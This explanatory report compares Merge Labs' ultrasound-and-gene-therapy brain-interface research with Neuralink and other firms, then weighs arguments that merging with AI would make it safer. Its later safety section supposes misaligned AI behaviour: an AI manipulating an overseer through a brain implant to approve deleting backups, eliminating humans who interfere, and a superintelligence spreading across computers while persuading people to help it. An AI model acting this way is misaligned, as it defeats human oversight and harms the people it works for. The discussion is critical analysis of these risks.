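The reporters from Shapiro's laboratory use gas vesicles, which are air-filled protein shells that some microbes make in order to float. Air reflects ultrasound strongly, so a cell full of gas vesicles shows up on a scan. This reveals only where the cell is. For a scan to show what the cell is doing, the echo has to change when the cell becomes active.

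Jin, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2023), in *Ultrasonic reporters of calcium for deep tissue imaging of cellular signals*, made it change with calcium, which flows into a neuron when it fires. A protein called GvpC normally sits on the outside of the shell and stiffens it. The team redesigned GvpC so that it responds to calcium:

1. The cell becomes active and its calcium level rises.
2. Calcium binds to the redesigned GvpC, which changes shape and loosens its grip on the shell.
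3. The shell is now more flexible, so it buckles under the pressure of an ultrasound pulse and returns a stronger, distorted echo.
4. When the calcium level falls, GvpC grips the shell again and the echo weakens.

The distortion helps a scanner tell the vesicles from ordinary tissue. Doubling a pulse's strength roughly doubles the echo from tissue, but not the echo from a buckling shell. A scanner can therefore send one full-strength pulse and two half-strength pulses, then subtract the two weaker echoes from the strong one. This removes almost all of the tissue's signal and leaves a signal from the vesicles.

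In a test tube, calcium made this signal 4.7 times stronger. In living mammalian cells, the increase was smaller but more than 170%. The reporter reached half its full response at a calcium concentration of 113 nanomolar, close to the level in many resting cells, so it should detect modest rises.

Measuring calcium could have a large advantage over measuring blood flow. Calcium enters a neuron within milliseconds of its firing, and ultrasound can take an image in about a millisecond, so the main limit on speed would be how quickly the protein responds. Researchers could also choose which types of neuron carry the reporter, whereas a blood vessel serves every cell around it.

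But the animal test did not measure activity in the mice's own neurons, which did not carry the reporter. Jin and colleagues put the reporter into cells in the laboratory, implanted those cells in the brains of mice, and imaged them through the skull while a drug activated receptors on the cells. A drug produces a much slower and stronger response than a passing thought does. *Engineering Ultrasonic Reporters for Imaging Cellular Enzyme Activity* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Shapiro supervised, still describes calcium sensing as an initial demonstration.

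Reporters also would not change the wavelength of sound, so at 15 MHz a scanner would still blur together all the neurons in a space about 0.1 millimetres across, unless only a few of them carried the reporter. It would also still lose most of its signal in a human skull. Norman told Core Memory that combining ultrasound and reporters would allow interfaces that cover the whole brain and are also very fast and specific. The reporters address the speed, but the signal loss in the skull is still an unsolved problem.

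### Getting the genes into the brain

A neuron makes gas vesicles only if it has the genes for them. Merge Labs has not said how it would deliver these genes, but Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, and there is no obvious alternative. The usual carrier is AAV, a small virus whose own genes researchers replace with the ones they want to deliver.

Shivaei (2025) explains in *A Viral Toolkit for Ultrasound Imaging of Cellular Activity and Gene Expression*, another thesis from Shapiro's laboratory, that gas vesicles are hard to deliver because a cell needs eight genes to make them. The genes don't fit into one AAV, so the laboratory split them among several. A neuron then has to receive every part in roughly the right proportions. If three viruses each reached half the neurons at random, only one neuron in eight would get all the genes.

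The laboratory has made this work in mice. *Ultrasound imaging of in situ transcriptional activity in opaque tissue* (2025) reports that the animals' own brain cells made gas vesicles, that the mice tolerated them well, and that ultrasound could image the same animal repeatedly for more than a month. The researchers also linked the vesicle genes to a genetic switch that active neurons turn on. When the mice had epileptic seizures, neurons in the hippocampus began to make vesicles, and that region appeared brighter on the scan.

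This is the best evidence that reporters could work in a living brain, but the process they tracked takes hours, because a neuron has to read the genes, make the proteins and assemble the shells. The scan shows that a region was recently very active, not what it is doing now. Shapiro's laboratory has one reporter that responds directly to calcium, tested in transplanted cells, and a slower one that works in an animal's own neurons. Merge Labs needs a single reporter that responds directly to calcium and works in the brain's own neurons.

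The gene therapy also needs to reach far more of the brain. Shivaei injected the viruses directly into the mouse's brain, where they spread to a limited area. A human brain is about 3,000 times heavier than a mouse's. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through an adult's brain, according to Core Memory, and making enough for one person would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

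Ultrasound may also help get genes into the brain. Most drugs and viruses in the bloodstream can't enter the brain because of the blood–brain barrier, the tightly sealed walls of its blood vessels. In Rice University's *Nonsurgical treatment shows promise for targeted seizure control*, researchers injected microbubbles into the blood and aimed low-intensity ultrasound at the hippocampus. The bubbles vibrated and opened tiny pores in the vessel walls, which let gene carriers through and closed within hours. *Acoustically Targeted Gene Delivery for Non-Invasive Neuroengineering*, a Caltech thesis, reports screening AAVs in non-human primates to find ones better suited to this method, and also combining such viruses with gas vesicles. This method would replace the needle, but it is designed to treat chosen spots, and covering the whole brain would mean opening much of the barrier that protects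 it.

### What nobody has shown yet

The results so far are real, but they come from different species and different conditions:

| What Merge Labs would need | Furthest stage so far |
|---|---|
| Images of brain activity through a gap or window in the skull | People |
| Images of brain activity through an intact skull | Mice; in people, Aleph has imaged only the vessels |
| Live decoding of a planned movement | Two monkeys with opened skulls |
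| Neurons that make their own gas vesicles | Mice |
| A fast calcium reporter working in an animal's own neurons | Not shown |
| Reporters throughout a large brain | Not shown |
| Decoding words or complex thoughts with ultrasound | Not shown |

Ultrasound can be useful even if not all of these are completed. A patient with depression might benefit from a device that tracked mood-related activity over minutes, without reporters. But someone who wanted, as Altman does, to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it would need the last row completed, and probably several of the others first.

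Nature's 2026 news article on Merge Labs raised similar doubts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*. The Nature article said that ultrasound measures brain activity indirectly and relatively slowly, that it cannot read a patient's intentions in real time, and that the technology would take decades to develop.

The objection about real time is slightly too strong, because Griggs and colleagues did decode intentions while the monkeys were still holding them, with a delay of about 800 milliseconds. This worked because the monkeys had to hold one simple intention for several seconds. A person steering a cursor changes direction much faster than that, and Griggs and colleagues accept that the blood response is a basic limit. They reply that many uses need only the goal of a movement, such as which object to pick up, and not its exact path.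 They also cite a study that scanned 100 times a second and tracked changes in blood flow spreading through the brain in steps of about 10 milliseconds. This suggests that blood flow carries some information about the timing of brain activity, but nobody has yet used that information to control anything.

Merge Labs largely concedes the objection that blood flow is too indirect a signal, since it would have little reason to attempt something as difficult as putting new genes into neurons if blood flow were enough. Blania told Core Memory that "there's still a lot of scientific risk". Shapiro responds that the approach depends on very recent advances, many of them made by people now at the company, which few researchers thought possible 15 years ago. Those advances are a good reason to fund the research, but they give little indication of how long the remaining steps will take, and the estimate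 of "decades" is also only a guess.

Safety is uncertain too. Shapiro points out that doctors routinely use ultrasound to image babies, which is reassuring about short exposures. But a pregnancy scan lasts minutes, and someone might wear a brain interface for hours every day. Zhang lists the effects of long-term exposure among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Ultrasound can also write to the brain to some extent. Beams that meet at one point change the pressure around the neurons there and alter how often they fire. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Merge Labs has hinted at combining this with sonogenetics, which uses genetic engineering to make chosen cells more sensitive to sound. Because ultrasound can reach several sites at once, this might help with conditions that involve many brain areas, such as depression, addiction or tinnitus. But sonogenetics would require another gene.

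### Is it non-invasive?

Researchers in this field use the word "non-invasive" loosely. Shapiro's laboratory said in its 2024 announcement that ultrasound could "noninvasively" image an adult's brain activity "by installing a permanent customized acoustic window". That window replaced a piece of the man's skull. *Innovation focus in 2023*, a commentary on the monkey experiments, described the interface as "non-implanted", although surgeons had cut an opening of about 24 by 24 millimetres in each animal's skull.

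This usage is sensible in some ways. The man needed skull surgery anyway, and once he had the window, each scan only required holding a probe against his head. Piercing the dura raises the risk of serious infections such as meningitis, and the ultrasound method stays outside it. Caltech describes the infection risk with the window as very small, and contrasts it with electrodes, which require surgery on the brain itself. A future device might need only a 14-millimetre hole, which neurosurgeons make routinely. Merge Labs might start with a device that rests on the dura, which would be safer than one that pierces the brain.

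Even so, a 14-millimetre hole in the skull would put off nearly everyone who can already type. Shapiro seems to recognise this. He told Core Memory that the long-term goal is to make the technology "non-invasive enough" for as many people as possible to use. That goal doesn't specify how invasive the device could be.

Gene therapy is harder to classify because it might involve no cutting. If a virus could travel through the bloodstream and cross the blood–brain barrier, a patient might need only an injection and an ultrasound session. That would barely count as invasive by the usual definition, which depends on surgery. But it would add new genes to a large number of the patient's neurons and make them produce proteins that human cells don't normally make. Doctors also have no established way to remove those genes afterward, whereas surgeons can remove most implants.

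## Merge Labs, Neuralink and the brain-interface companies of 2026

Unlike Merge Labs, Neuralink puts electrodes directly into the brain. A surgeon opens the patient's skull and a robot inserts the electrodes, which pick up a clear signal from a small area. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials. Merge Labs has not announced any human tests of its own technology, so only Neuralink has results on most points of comparison.

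### What implanted electrodes can do now

Before his operation, Noland Arbaugh used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick he held in his mouth. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of his skull, and Neuralink's robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The implant is about the size of a US quarter and connects wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking about where it should go, which lets him browse the web, send messages and play chess. In Neuralink's *Clinical Trials*, he credits the company with helping him find work.

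Vance's claim that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" is an exaggeration. The implant sends his intended movements to a computer, and if he uses an AI system there, he reads its answers on a screen like everyone else. Vance also makes the fair point that the first person to get a Neuralink implant was bound to get the worst one the company would ever make.

Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Neuralink permission in late November 2026 to start LINK, a pivotal trial. Companies run these late-stage trials to support an application to sell a device. Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the US and says people with ALS may be eligible, but it has not said how many people will take part or how long it will last. The implant is still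 experimental.

Neuralink has published less about its patients than its progress might suggest. The Drey Dossier, a commentator on Substack, complained on 1 December that the company had not yet published the peer-reviewed paper it had promised on its human trial. One Neuralink participant has controlled a cursor better than T15, the man with ALS, but that result is also unpublished.

The best detailed evidence therefore comes from a university. Card and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Davis, followed T15 for nearly two years. He used his implant to communicate 183,060 sentences, or almost two million words, and rated the decoder's accuracy after each one:

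| T15's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct straight away | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by T15 | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | about 8% |

He applied "correct" strictly, and would reject a sentence that had "cat" where he meant "cats". He used "mostly correct" more loosely, and gave that rating to a sentence that came out as "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

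The study's most quoted figure, a word accuracy above 99%, comes from tests in which T15 repeated sentences from a screen. When he tried to say them aloud, he averaged about 31 words a minute. He later found it less tiring to mouth words silently, which raised his speed in these tests to about 50 words a minute and lowered accuracy to 96.5%. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors fell at random, roughly a third of his sentences would contain at least one at that accuracy (0.965^11 ≈ 0.68). Fatigue, long utterances and unusual topics made everyday use harder than the tests.

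T15 found the system useful anyway. For the first nine months he could use it only when a researcher came to set it up, and he averaged 3.7 hours a day. Once his carers were allowed to set it up, he averaged 9.5 hours a day, and he sometimes went 19 hours without further help. He also used the neural cursor for about two hours a day to control his own computer.

Neuralink's clearest advance over T15's wired system is that its implant sits entirely under the skin. A wired system needs a permanent opening in the skin, which is an infection risk, and ties the user to a cart of equipment. Neuralink is now running its own speech trial as well as the one for controlling computers and robotic arms. It plans another to restore some vision to blind people, and has put a visual implant in a blind cat.

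### Merge Labs and Neuralink side by side

As of early December 2026, the two companies compare like this:

| | Neuralink | Merge Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Electrodes that record neurons' electrical signals | Ultrasound, plus engineered proteins inside neurons |
| Brain coverage | Small areas around the threads | Most or all of the brain is the goal; no results |
| Surgery | A hole in the skull and threads in brain tissue | Nothing in brain tissue; an early device might still need a hole in the skull |
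| People treated | More than 30 trial participants | None announced |
| Stage | Cleared to start a pivotal trial | Laboratory research |
| Performance | Cursor control, largely unpublished | No results |
| Money raised | About $1.24 billion | $252 million |
| First intended users | People with paralysis or speech loss, later blindness | Patients first, then people in general |

Merge Labs hopes to make its largest gain in coverage, the share of the brain a device can reach. Aleph, which is itself developing ultrasound imaging, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. That estimate applies fairly directly to Neuralink's first planned device, which had 1,024 channels, and it looks generous. If each electrode picks up neurons within a tenth of a millimetre, 1,000 of them cover about 4 cubic millimetres of a brain that measures roughly 1.2 million, or about 0.0003%.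 That is enough to control a cursor, but sharing a memory or a half-formed idea would probably require much more, because the activity involved is spread across many regions.

Merge Labs believes that bandwidth and brain coverage both need to increase "by several orders of magnitude", meaning at least a hundredfold and probably a thousandfold or more. Judging by the founders' monkey experiments, its technology starts well behind the electrodes it wants to surpass.

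Merge Labs has published no human data, and *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in BCI.INTEL's industry database, lists the project as pre-clinical. Its scientific founders had imaged a man's brain activity through a plastic window in his skull before the company existed.

In September, Merge Labs took its most concrete step since its launch by licensing ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network, a maker of handheld scanners. Butterfly's chips produce and detect sound with microscopic moving parts on silicon, so they could plausibly be used in a device small enough to wear. Business Wire's *Merge Labs and Butterfly Network Partner to Advance Ultrasound-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) announced that Merge Labs would pay licence fees, commit to buying hardware and probably owe royalties on any future products. Merge Labs agreed to use no other supplier for this type of chip, but Butterfly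 can still license its technology to competitors. The deal gives Merge Labs better tools for its research but does not address the proteins or how to get their genes into a human brain.

Neuralink has raised about five times as much as Merge Labs, according to PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026). Its 2025 round valued it at $9 billion, more than ten times the $850 million reported for Merge Labs. By July 2026, employees and early investors were selling Neuralink shares privately at prices that implied a valuation of $29 billion to $42 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克旗下脑机接口公司Neuralink估值增长四倍，达420亿美元* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. These prices are a poor guide to how well the implant works, because they come from occasional trades in an unlisted company and, according to the article, rose partly on enthusiasm for anything connected to Musk after SpaceX's stock-market debut.

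Merge Labs and Neuralink differ less in their intended users than in their technology. Both plan to start with patients. Merge Labs is more open about wanting to go beyond them, and WIRED quotes its aim of making something "that we ourselves want to use". Neuralink's current trials are all for people with serious disabilities, but its long-term plans have always included healthy people.

### Why Musk wanted a faster connection

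Musk thought that people exchange information with computers too slowly, and that this would leave them helpless once AI became much smarter. "If you assume any rate of advancement in AI, we'll be left behind," he said in 2016, the year he founded Neuralink. The article *Neural lace cyborgs elon musk* explains his reasoning that a phone already lets its owner answer almost any question or reach millions of people at once, but its usefulness is limited by how fast information gets into and out of the person's head. He proposed a "neural lace", a fine mesh of electronics in the brain that would let humans merge with digital intelligence.

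In a 2017 interview that Bashkansky quotes, Elon Musk said that with a close enough connection, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'" because "it would be you". He compared this to the relationship between the cortex, which handles planning and reasoning, and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and basic drives. The two sometimes pull in different directions, but most people experience them as one self. A year later he said humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*.

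Musk repeated the argument on Lex Fridman's podcast in August 2024, saying Neuralink's long-term aspiration was "to improve the AI human symbiosis by increasing the bandwidth of the communication". He said that for an AI that communicates at terabits per second, talking to a person who communicates at bits per second would be "like talking to a tree". T15's cursor would take about 11,000 years to transmit one terabit, or a trillion bits. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat*, reported Musk's prediction that someone with the implant would outplay a professional gamer within a few years.

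It is hard to find Musk making the bandwidth argument in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten. He compared humans to chimpanzees, who could hardly expect to be in charge of a far more intelligent species. When the interviewer asked why he now seemed so relaxed, he said he saw no way to stop AI's momentum and added, "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

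Musk's answers about losing control surprisingly did not mention Neuralink, which he founded partly to keep humans from becoming to AI what chimpanzees are to humans. He may have lost confidence that an implant will be ready in time, or he may only have been answering the questions he was asked. One interview is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, and Vance's profile still describes him as expecting humans and machines to merge.

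OpenAI gives a much less dramatic reason for backing Merge Labs. It expects BCIs to offer new ways to "communicate, learn, and interact with technology", but it does not claim that people without them will be left behind or unsafe.

Altman's 2017 essay was closer to Musk's view, since both men thought that humans who failed to merge would lose their place to AI. But Musk was worried about the slow connection between people and computers, so a faster one was an obvious remedy. Altman was worried about a conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant, and the speed of the connection matters much less to that.

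By 2025 Altman had moved further from Musk's argument. He put alignment first and treated plugging in as a choice that some people would make. In December 2026 he moved partway back, saying that brain interfaces might make people smarter and so let them live safely with smarter AI. But his remark was about how well people understand AI, while Musk's argument is about how quickly they can communicate with it. They also seem to want different devices. Altman has said he might be happy with one that only reads his thoughts, but Musk's symbiosis would need a fast connection in both directions.

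### AI people who have joined the field

The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who works at Google, joined a start-up called Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. Subsense wants users to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, much like an allergy spray. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would control them to stimulate neurons in a chosen area or read their activity. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) calls the method non-surgical but "still quite invasive", a description that could also apply to Merge Labs' gene therapy. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed at the launch event was a non-working mock-up.

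Kurzweil told the audience that "ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain", because external devices slow down people's access to AI. Musk makes the same argument about bandwidth but also presents AI as a threat. Kurzweil's support will help Subsense get attention, but he is advising on its products and vision, and his predictions about AI do not make nanoparticles more likely to work.

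Naomi Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI on 23 July 2026 and started the next day as a founding researcher at Conduit, the thought-to-text start-up. Conduit records people's brain activity while they do things such as writing. It then trains a model to predict, from the recording alone, something close in meaning to what they wrote. One of Conduit's co-founders went into neurotechnology because of the 2017 interview in which Musk said the AI "would be you".

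Conduit is betting that data matters more than surgery. Few people will accept a chip in their brain, so a company that uses wearable sensors can collect far more hours of recordings. Bashkansky reports that the model's predictions improve by the same amount with every tenfold increase in hours of data. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours takes 9,000 more hours of recording, and the next improvement of that size takes another 90,000. Language models have improved in a similar way for years, and she compares Conduit's current stage to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that wrote fluently but often made little sense.

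Aleph is sceptical of this kind of approach, arguing that physics blurs recordings of the brain's electric and magnetic fields from outside the head, and that even millions of sensors would not remove the blur. Bashkansky accepts that noise sets a limit but says Conduit is not near it for most types of sensor. She also thinks the recordings need not be perfect, because a language model can fill in the gaps, just as a map helps a phone with a poor GPS signal work out which street it is on. But the model may replace an unusual thought with a more likely one, which is also a risk with T15's speech decoder. She is vague about Conduit's hardware, so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right.

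Bridge Neurotech, which came out of stealth in October 2026, is the closest thing to a direct competitor for Merge Labs. Its founder, Will Biederman, developed the chip used in Neuralink's first implants while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and later co-founded Forest Neurotech with two of Merge Labs' founders. Constantin reports that Bridge will use Butterfly's chips too. Merge Labs has raised almost 19 times as much as Bridge's $13.5 million, but Bridge is already recruiting for its first human study. If Bridge gets useful signals through ordinary skulls, that would support the physics behind Merge Labs' approach but also strengthen a competitor.

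Altman and Musk appear to be the only heads of major AI companies who have founded BCI companies. Kurzweil does not run Google, and Bashkansky was one researcher among many at OpenAI. These moves show that the idea appeals to some people who know AI well, but they are too few to show a broad move from AI into neurotechnology.

Most of the money invested in BCI companies has gone to firms other than Neuralink and Merge Labs. PL Neuro tracks 31 BCI companies that have raised $4.32 billion in total, 29% of it by Neuralink and 6% by Merge Labs. Max Hodak, a former president of Neuralink, now leads Science Corporation, which raised $400 million in November at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026). Its retinal implant, PRIMA, helps people with a common form of blindness recover some vision and is already available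 in Germany, while neither Neuralink nor Merge Labs has a product on the market.

### Are they really rivals?

Musk and Altman are certainly rivals. In the Economist interview, Musk again criticised Altman for turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, although he said he was willing to put personal differences aside for the good of the world. Neuralink and Merge Labs also have similar long-term aims, which Musk calls "symbiosis" and Merge Labs calls "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Bowden therefore had reason to see OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs as part of the two men's competition.

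Neuralink and Merge Labs probably won't compete for the same patients at first, because ultrasound's slow readings suit conditions such as depression better than cursor control. Neuralink's closest competitors also use electrodes. Synchron, which puts them in a blood vessel, is planning its own pivotal trial. Precision Neuroscience, which makes thin films of electrodes, raised $250 million in September at a valuation of just over $1 billion, according to *The brain can recover* (Dina, 2026). Merge Labs' competitors are the ultrasound companies, including Bridge, Aleph and Gestala, a Chinese start-up founded in 2025 that has raised about $84 million.

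The technologies could also converge. On 17 November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made partly of living cells, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain and form connections. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons' activity, and light would stimulate them. The approach is attractive because every thread Neuralink pushes into the cortex displaces some tissue, while neurons could reach into the brain by growing.

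Like Merge Labs' proteins, this would put engineered biology between the brain and the machine. But a patent does not require a working device, and Neuralink has given no sign that it plans to replace its threads. The inventors include Hodak and Alan Mardinly, who founded Science Corporation in 2021, so at least part of the work is probably more than five years old.

Merge Labs would become a real competitor to Neuralink if it could offer healthy people a fast interface without surgery, because Neuralink would struggle to persuade them to have an operation. For now, people with ALS can ask to join Neuralink's trial, while Merge Labs has no trial.

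## Whether a brain interface would make advanced AI safer

Merge Labs and Neuralink can both justify their work on medical grounds. The idea that a brain interface would also protect people from advanced AI needs its own justification, and supporters of merging have offered four:

- Joining removes the conflict. Altman hoped in 2017 that humans and AI would stop competing if they formed one team. Strad, a recent graduate who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns this into a claim about the AI's goals. If an AI were part of people, its motives would be "intrinsically tied to ours", more firmly than programming could tie them.
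- More bandwidth lets people keep up. Musk thinks AI will leave people behind because they exchange information with it so slowly. In *We have to Upgrade* (2023), the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argues that humans will lose control soon after AI matches them, and that they have no good future unless they become superintelligent too.
- A direct channel lets AI understand what people intend. OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from brain signals. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, suggests that an AI system with enough brain data might express a person's desires better than the person can.
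- A BCI makes AI meaningful to human life. Blania came to this view while thinking about how soon AGI might arrive. He told Core Memory that a device that helps people imagine and understand more "makes this technology meaningful to us" and widens their experience of the world.

Two of these claims are about alignment. An AI's goals should improve if joining tied its motives to its user's, or if a direct channel let it learn what people want. The bandwidth argument is about making people more capable, which would help with safety only if they could then correct or restrain AI. Blania's argument is about what people would gain from living with advanced AI, and would apply even if the AI were perfectly safe.

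Robert Long makes a similar distinction in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021). He separates enhancing human intelligence and merging with AI from a more modest use, which is giving researchers more or better data for aligning AI systems. Researchers have begun to test only this last use.

### Would joining change the AI's goals?

Musk compared a merged AI to the cortex, which most people experience as part of the same self as their basic drives. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, quotes the writer Tim Urban, who interviewed Musk in 2017 and at first found this hard to picture. Urban kept imagining an AI whose voice he could hear in his head. He eventually decided that the AI "would be me", and that if it disagreed with him about a plan, he would experience an internal debate.

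But an AI can feel like part of someone and still have different goals. niplav points out that a misaligned superintelligence would be a smarter planner than the cortex and have its own aims, unlike the limbic system, which handles the drives in Musk's comparison. The feeling of unity could even make things worse. A user who sees an AI system recommend a risky investment on a screen can recognize it as advice and ask for reasons, but she is less likely to question a recommendation that feels like her own hunch.

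niplav also looked for an explanation of how merging would align an AI and found none. Most proposals amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers, inspect its workings and switch it off, so a BCI would speed these things up without adding a new method. And a misaligned system would have a reason to get rid of any human who could interfere with its plans, including one connected to it. For merging to help, the AI would already have to be aligned.

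The order of steps matters even more if the link can write to the brain. People have long experience with verbal manipulation and have some defences against it. niplav doubts that the brain has any comparable defence against an opponent acting directly on its neurons. Suppose an AI system requests permission to delete a company's backups, and the person in charge feels uneasy. If her implant can also treat anxiety, a misaligned system could use it to suppress her unease without addressing the cause.

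In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Shulman (2023) makes a strong argument against relying on a brain interface for safety. Giving an advanced AI read and write access to human brains is dangerous if people don't trust it, so nobody should do it. If the AI is trying to help, it will understand people very well through ordinary speech, which makes the interface mostly unnecessary.

Supporters could reply that early advanced AI systems will be reliable enough to use but not to leave unsupervised. niplav suggests that a BCI might then let a person follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and spot a bad plan, or do the long-term planning while the AI handles the short steps. These ideas are reasonable, but once the AI became more capable than the person, the person would slow the pair down. Developers who left people out would have faster systems, so keeping people involved would probably require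 a rule.

### A bandwidth estimate

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of how fast people act, perceive and remember. They counted only differences that matter to the task, so a typist who hits the right key slightly harder conveys no extra information. For most of the activities, the rate was around 10 bits per second.

In their typing example, a skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters per word. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

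The same calculation works for a language model, which writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters in English. Speeds vary between models, so 100 tokens a second is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a single copy of a large model:

- Typist: 10 characters a second × 1 bit = 10 bits per second
- Speaker at 160 words a minute: about 13 characters a second × 1 bit = 13 bits per second
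- Language model: 100 tokens a second × 4 characters × 1 bit = 400 bits per second

By these figures, the model is 40 times faster than the typist and about 30 times faster than the speaker. Zheng and Meister also list a higher estimate for speech, 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The method behind that estimate would presumably raise the model's figure too, so the ratio would not change much.

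This gap is far smaller than Musk's comparison of terabits with bits suggests. His terabit figure for AI makes sense for raw data moving between machines, but text from one model, measured the same way as human speech, comes to a few hundred bits per second.

Even so, a BCI would be unlikely to close the gap. The highest rate in Zheng and Meister's review is 50 bits per second, for recognising objects. If an interface let someone express thoughts that fast, one copy of the model would still be eight times faster, and a developer can run thousands of copies. niplav argues more generally that if a BCI doubles a supervisor's speed, the advantage disappears as soon as the AI's speed doubles too.

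Supervising AI also involves reading, which a faster way of giving orders would not speed up. At 100 tokens a second, an AI agent could write 288,000 words in an hour. At 300 words a minute, a person would need 16 hours to read that much.

### Is the limit in the channel or in thought?

The bandwidth argument assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. Zheng and Meister call this belief "the Musk illusion". Because people could think any of a thousand things in the next second, they feel as though they could think them all at once, but they can only think them one at a time.

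Zheng and Meister's best evidence comes from tasks that involve little movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. One record holder memorized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. He was mostly looking during that time, so his fingers can hardly have limited him. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he might as well use a telephone.

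Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, replies that these measurements all come from people doing ordinary tasks with ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that never reaches the hands or mouth. How fast such a stream might be is an open question that experiments could answer.

Jiang still doubts that it is thousands of times faster than speech. Someone solving a cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn, and carries out each turn with well-practised grip and finger movements. A BCI could replace the fingers, but the person would still have to make the decisions. Evolution may also have matched the brain's pace to the body's. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet their rhythms have changed very little, perhaps because muscles still work at about the same speed.

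Low bandwidth is less of a handicap than it sounds, because people who share a background can say a great deal in a few words. A friend who hears "the usual place at seven" knows where to go, when, and probably what to wear. An AI system that knows its user well can understand similarly brief messages without access to her brain.

Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, defends fast interfaces in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares a BCI to a speed camera, which has to take a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. A BCI may likewise need to record a huge amount of brain activity to recover 10 bits of intention. Angle has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but he is right, and T15's implant is a good example. His point justifies more electrodes, but it doesn't suggest that people have much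 more to say.

Controlling an AI system may not take much bandwidth, since an order to stop can be a single bit. But understanding a situation well enough to know when to give that order takes time, so Shulman thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought.

### Upgrading the human

If thought is the bottleneck, people would have to improve their thinking. Trent McConaghy, an engineer and entrepreneur, has the most ambitious plan for this. He calls it "bci/acc", short for BCI accelerationism, and reaches it by rejecting the alternatives. As McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, sees it:

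1. People cannot cage a superintelligence, because it would spread itself across many computers and talk gullible humans into helping it.
2. They cannot slow AI down, because nobody has working brakes.
3. Safety measures added after training fail, because users keep finding ways around them.
4. So humans need a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware that lets them match AI.

His substrate is a silicon "co-brain" with at least 100 times the storage and computing power of a biological brain. At first the slow connection would limit it, but each generation of BCI would let the silicon part do more, until it did nearly all of the person's thinking. Eventually the person could do without the biological part. He tells his audience to remember that "it's all still you."

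McConaghy's commercial plan is more practical than this goal. He would begin with products people might buy for their own sake, such as silent messaging and glasses that record memories and play them back. Sales would pay for better devices, and users would eventually want more invasive ones. If Western governments did not allow them, he expects smaller countries to do so first.

The co-brain is the weak point in the safety argument. Once silicon does nearly all the thinking, whether the result is still the person depends on the silicon's goals, and someone has to align them. Shulman expects brains to stay much the same while AI improves quickly, so a human–AI cyborg would soon be basically an AI system. He estimates that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most.

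Ball's case is more cautious. He compares AI to writing, which let people look at their own thoughts and so build longer chains of reasoning. He expects everyone to end up like the chief executive of a huge company staffed by AI, and thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way to cope with the resulting complexity. He also suggests that AI might need access to people's tacit knowledge, the things they know how to do but can't fully explain. He admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let humans keep pace.

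Writing is a good precedent, but it didn't require access to the brain. Ball concedes that a breakthrough in ordinary interface design might be enough. A clear summary of what a thousand AI agents did overnight could help their human manager more than a faster way to send them instructions.

Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* reports that Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who led the Allen Institute for Brain Science, thought boosting brain power would require reading and controlling the activity of individual neurons, which for now means surgery. Shulman is sceptical even of surgical implants, because much of the variation in human ability arises while the brain is developing, and an implant in an adult comes too late to change it.

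### Would it arrive in time?

Blania expects Merge Labs' work to take "many years". Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly AI advances, and forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than two decades.

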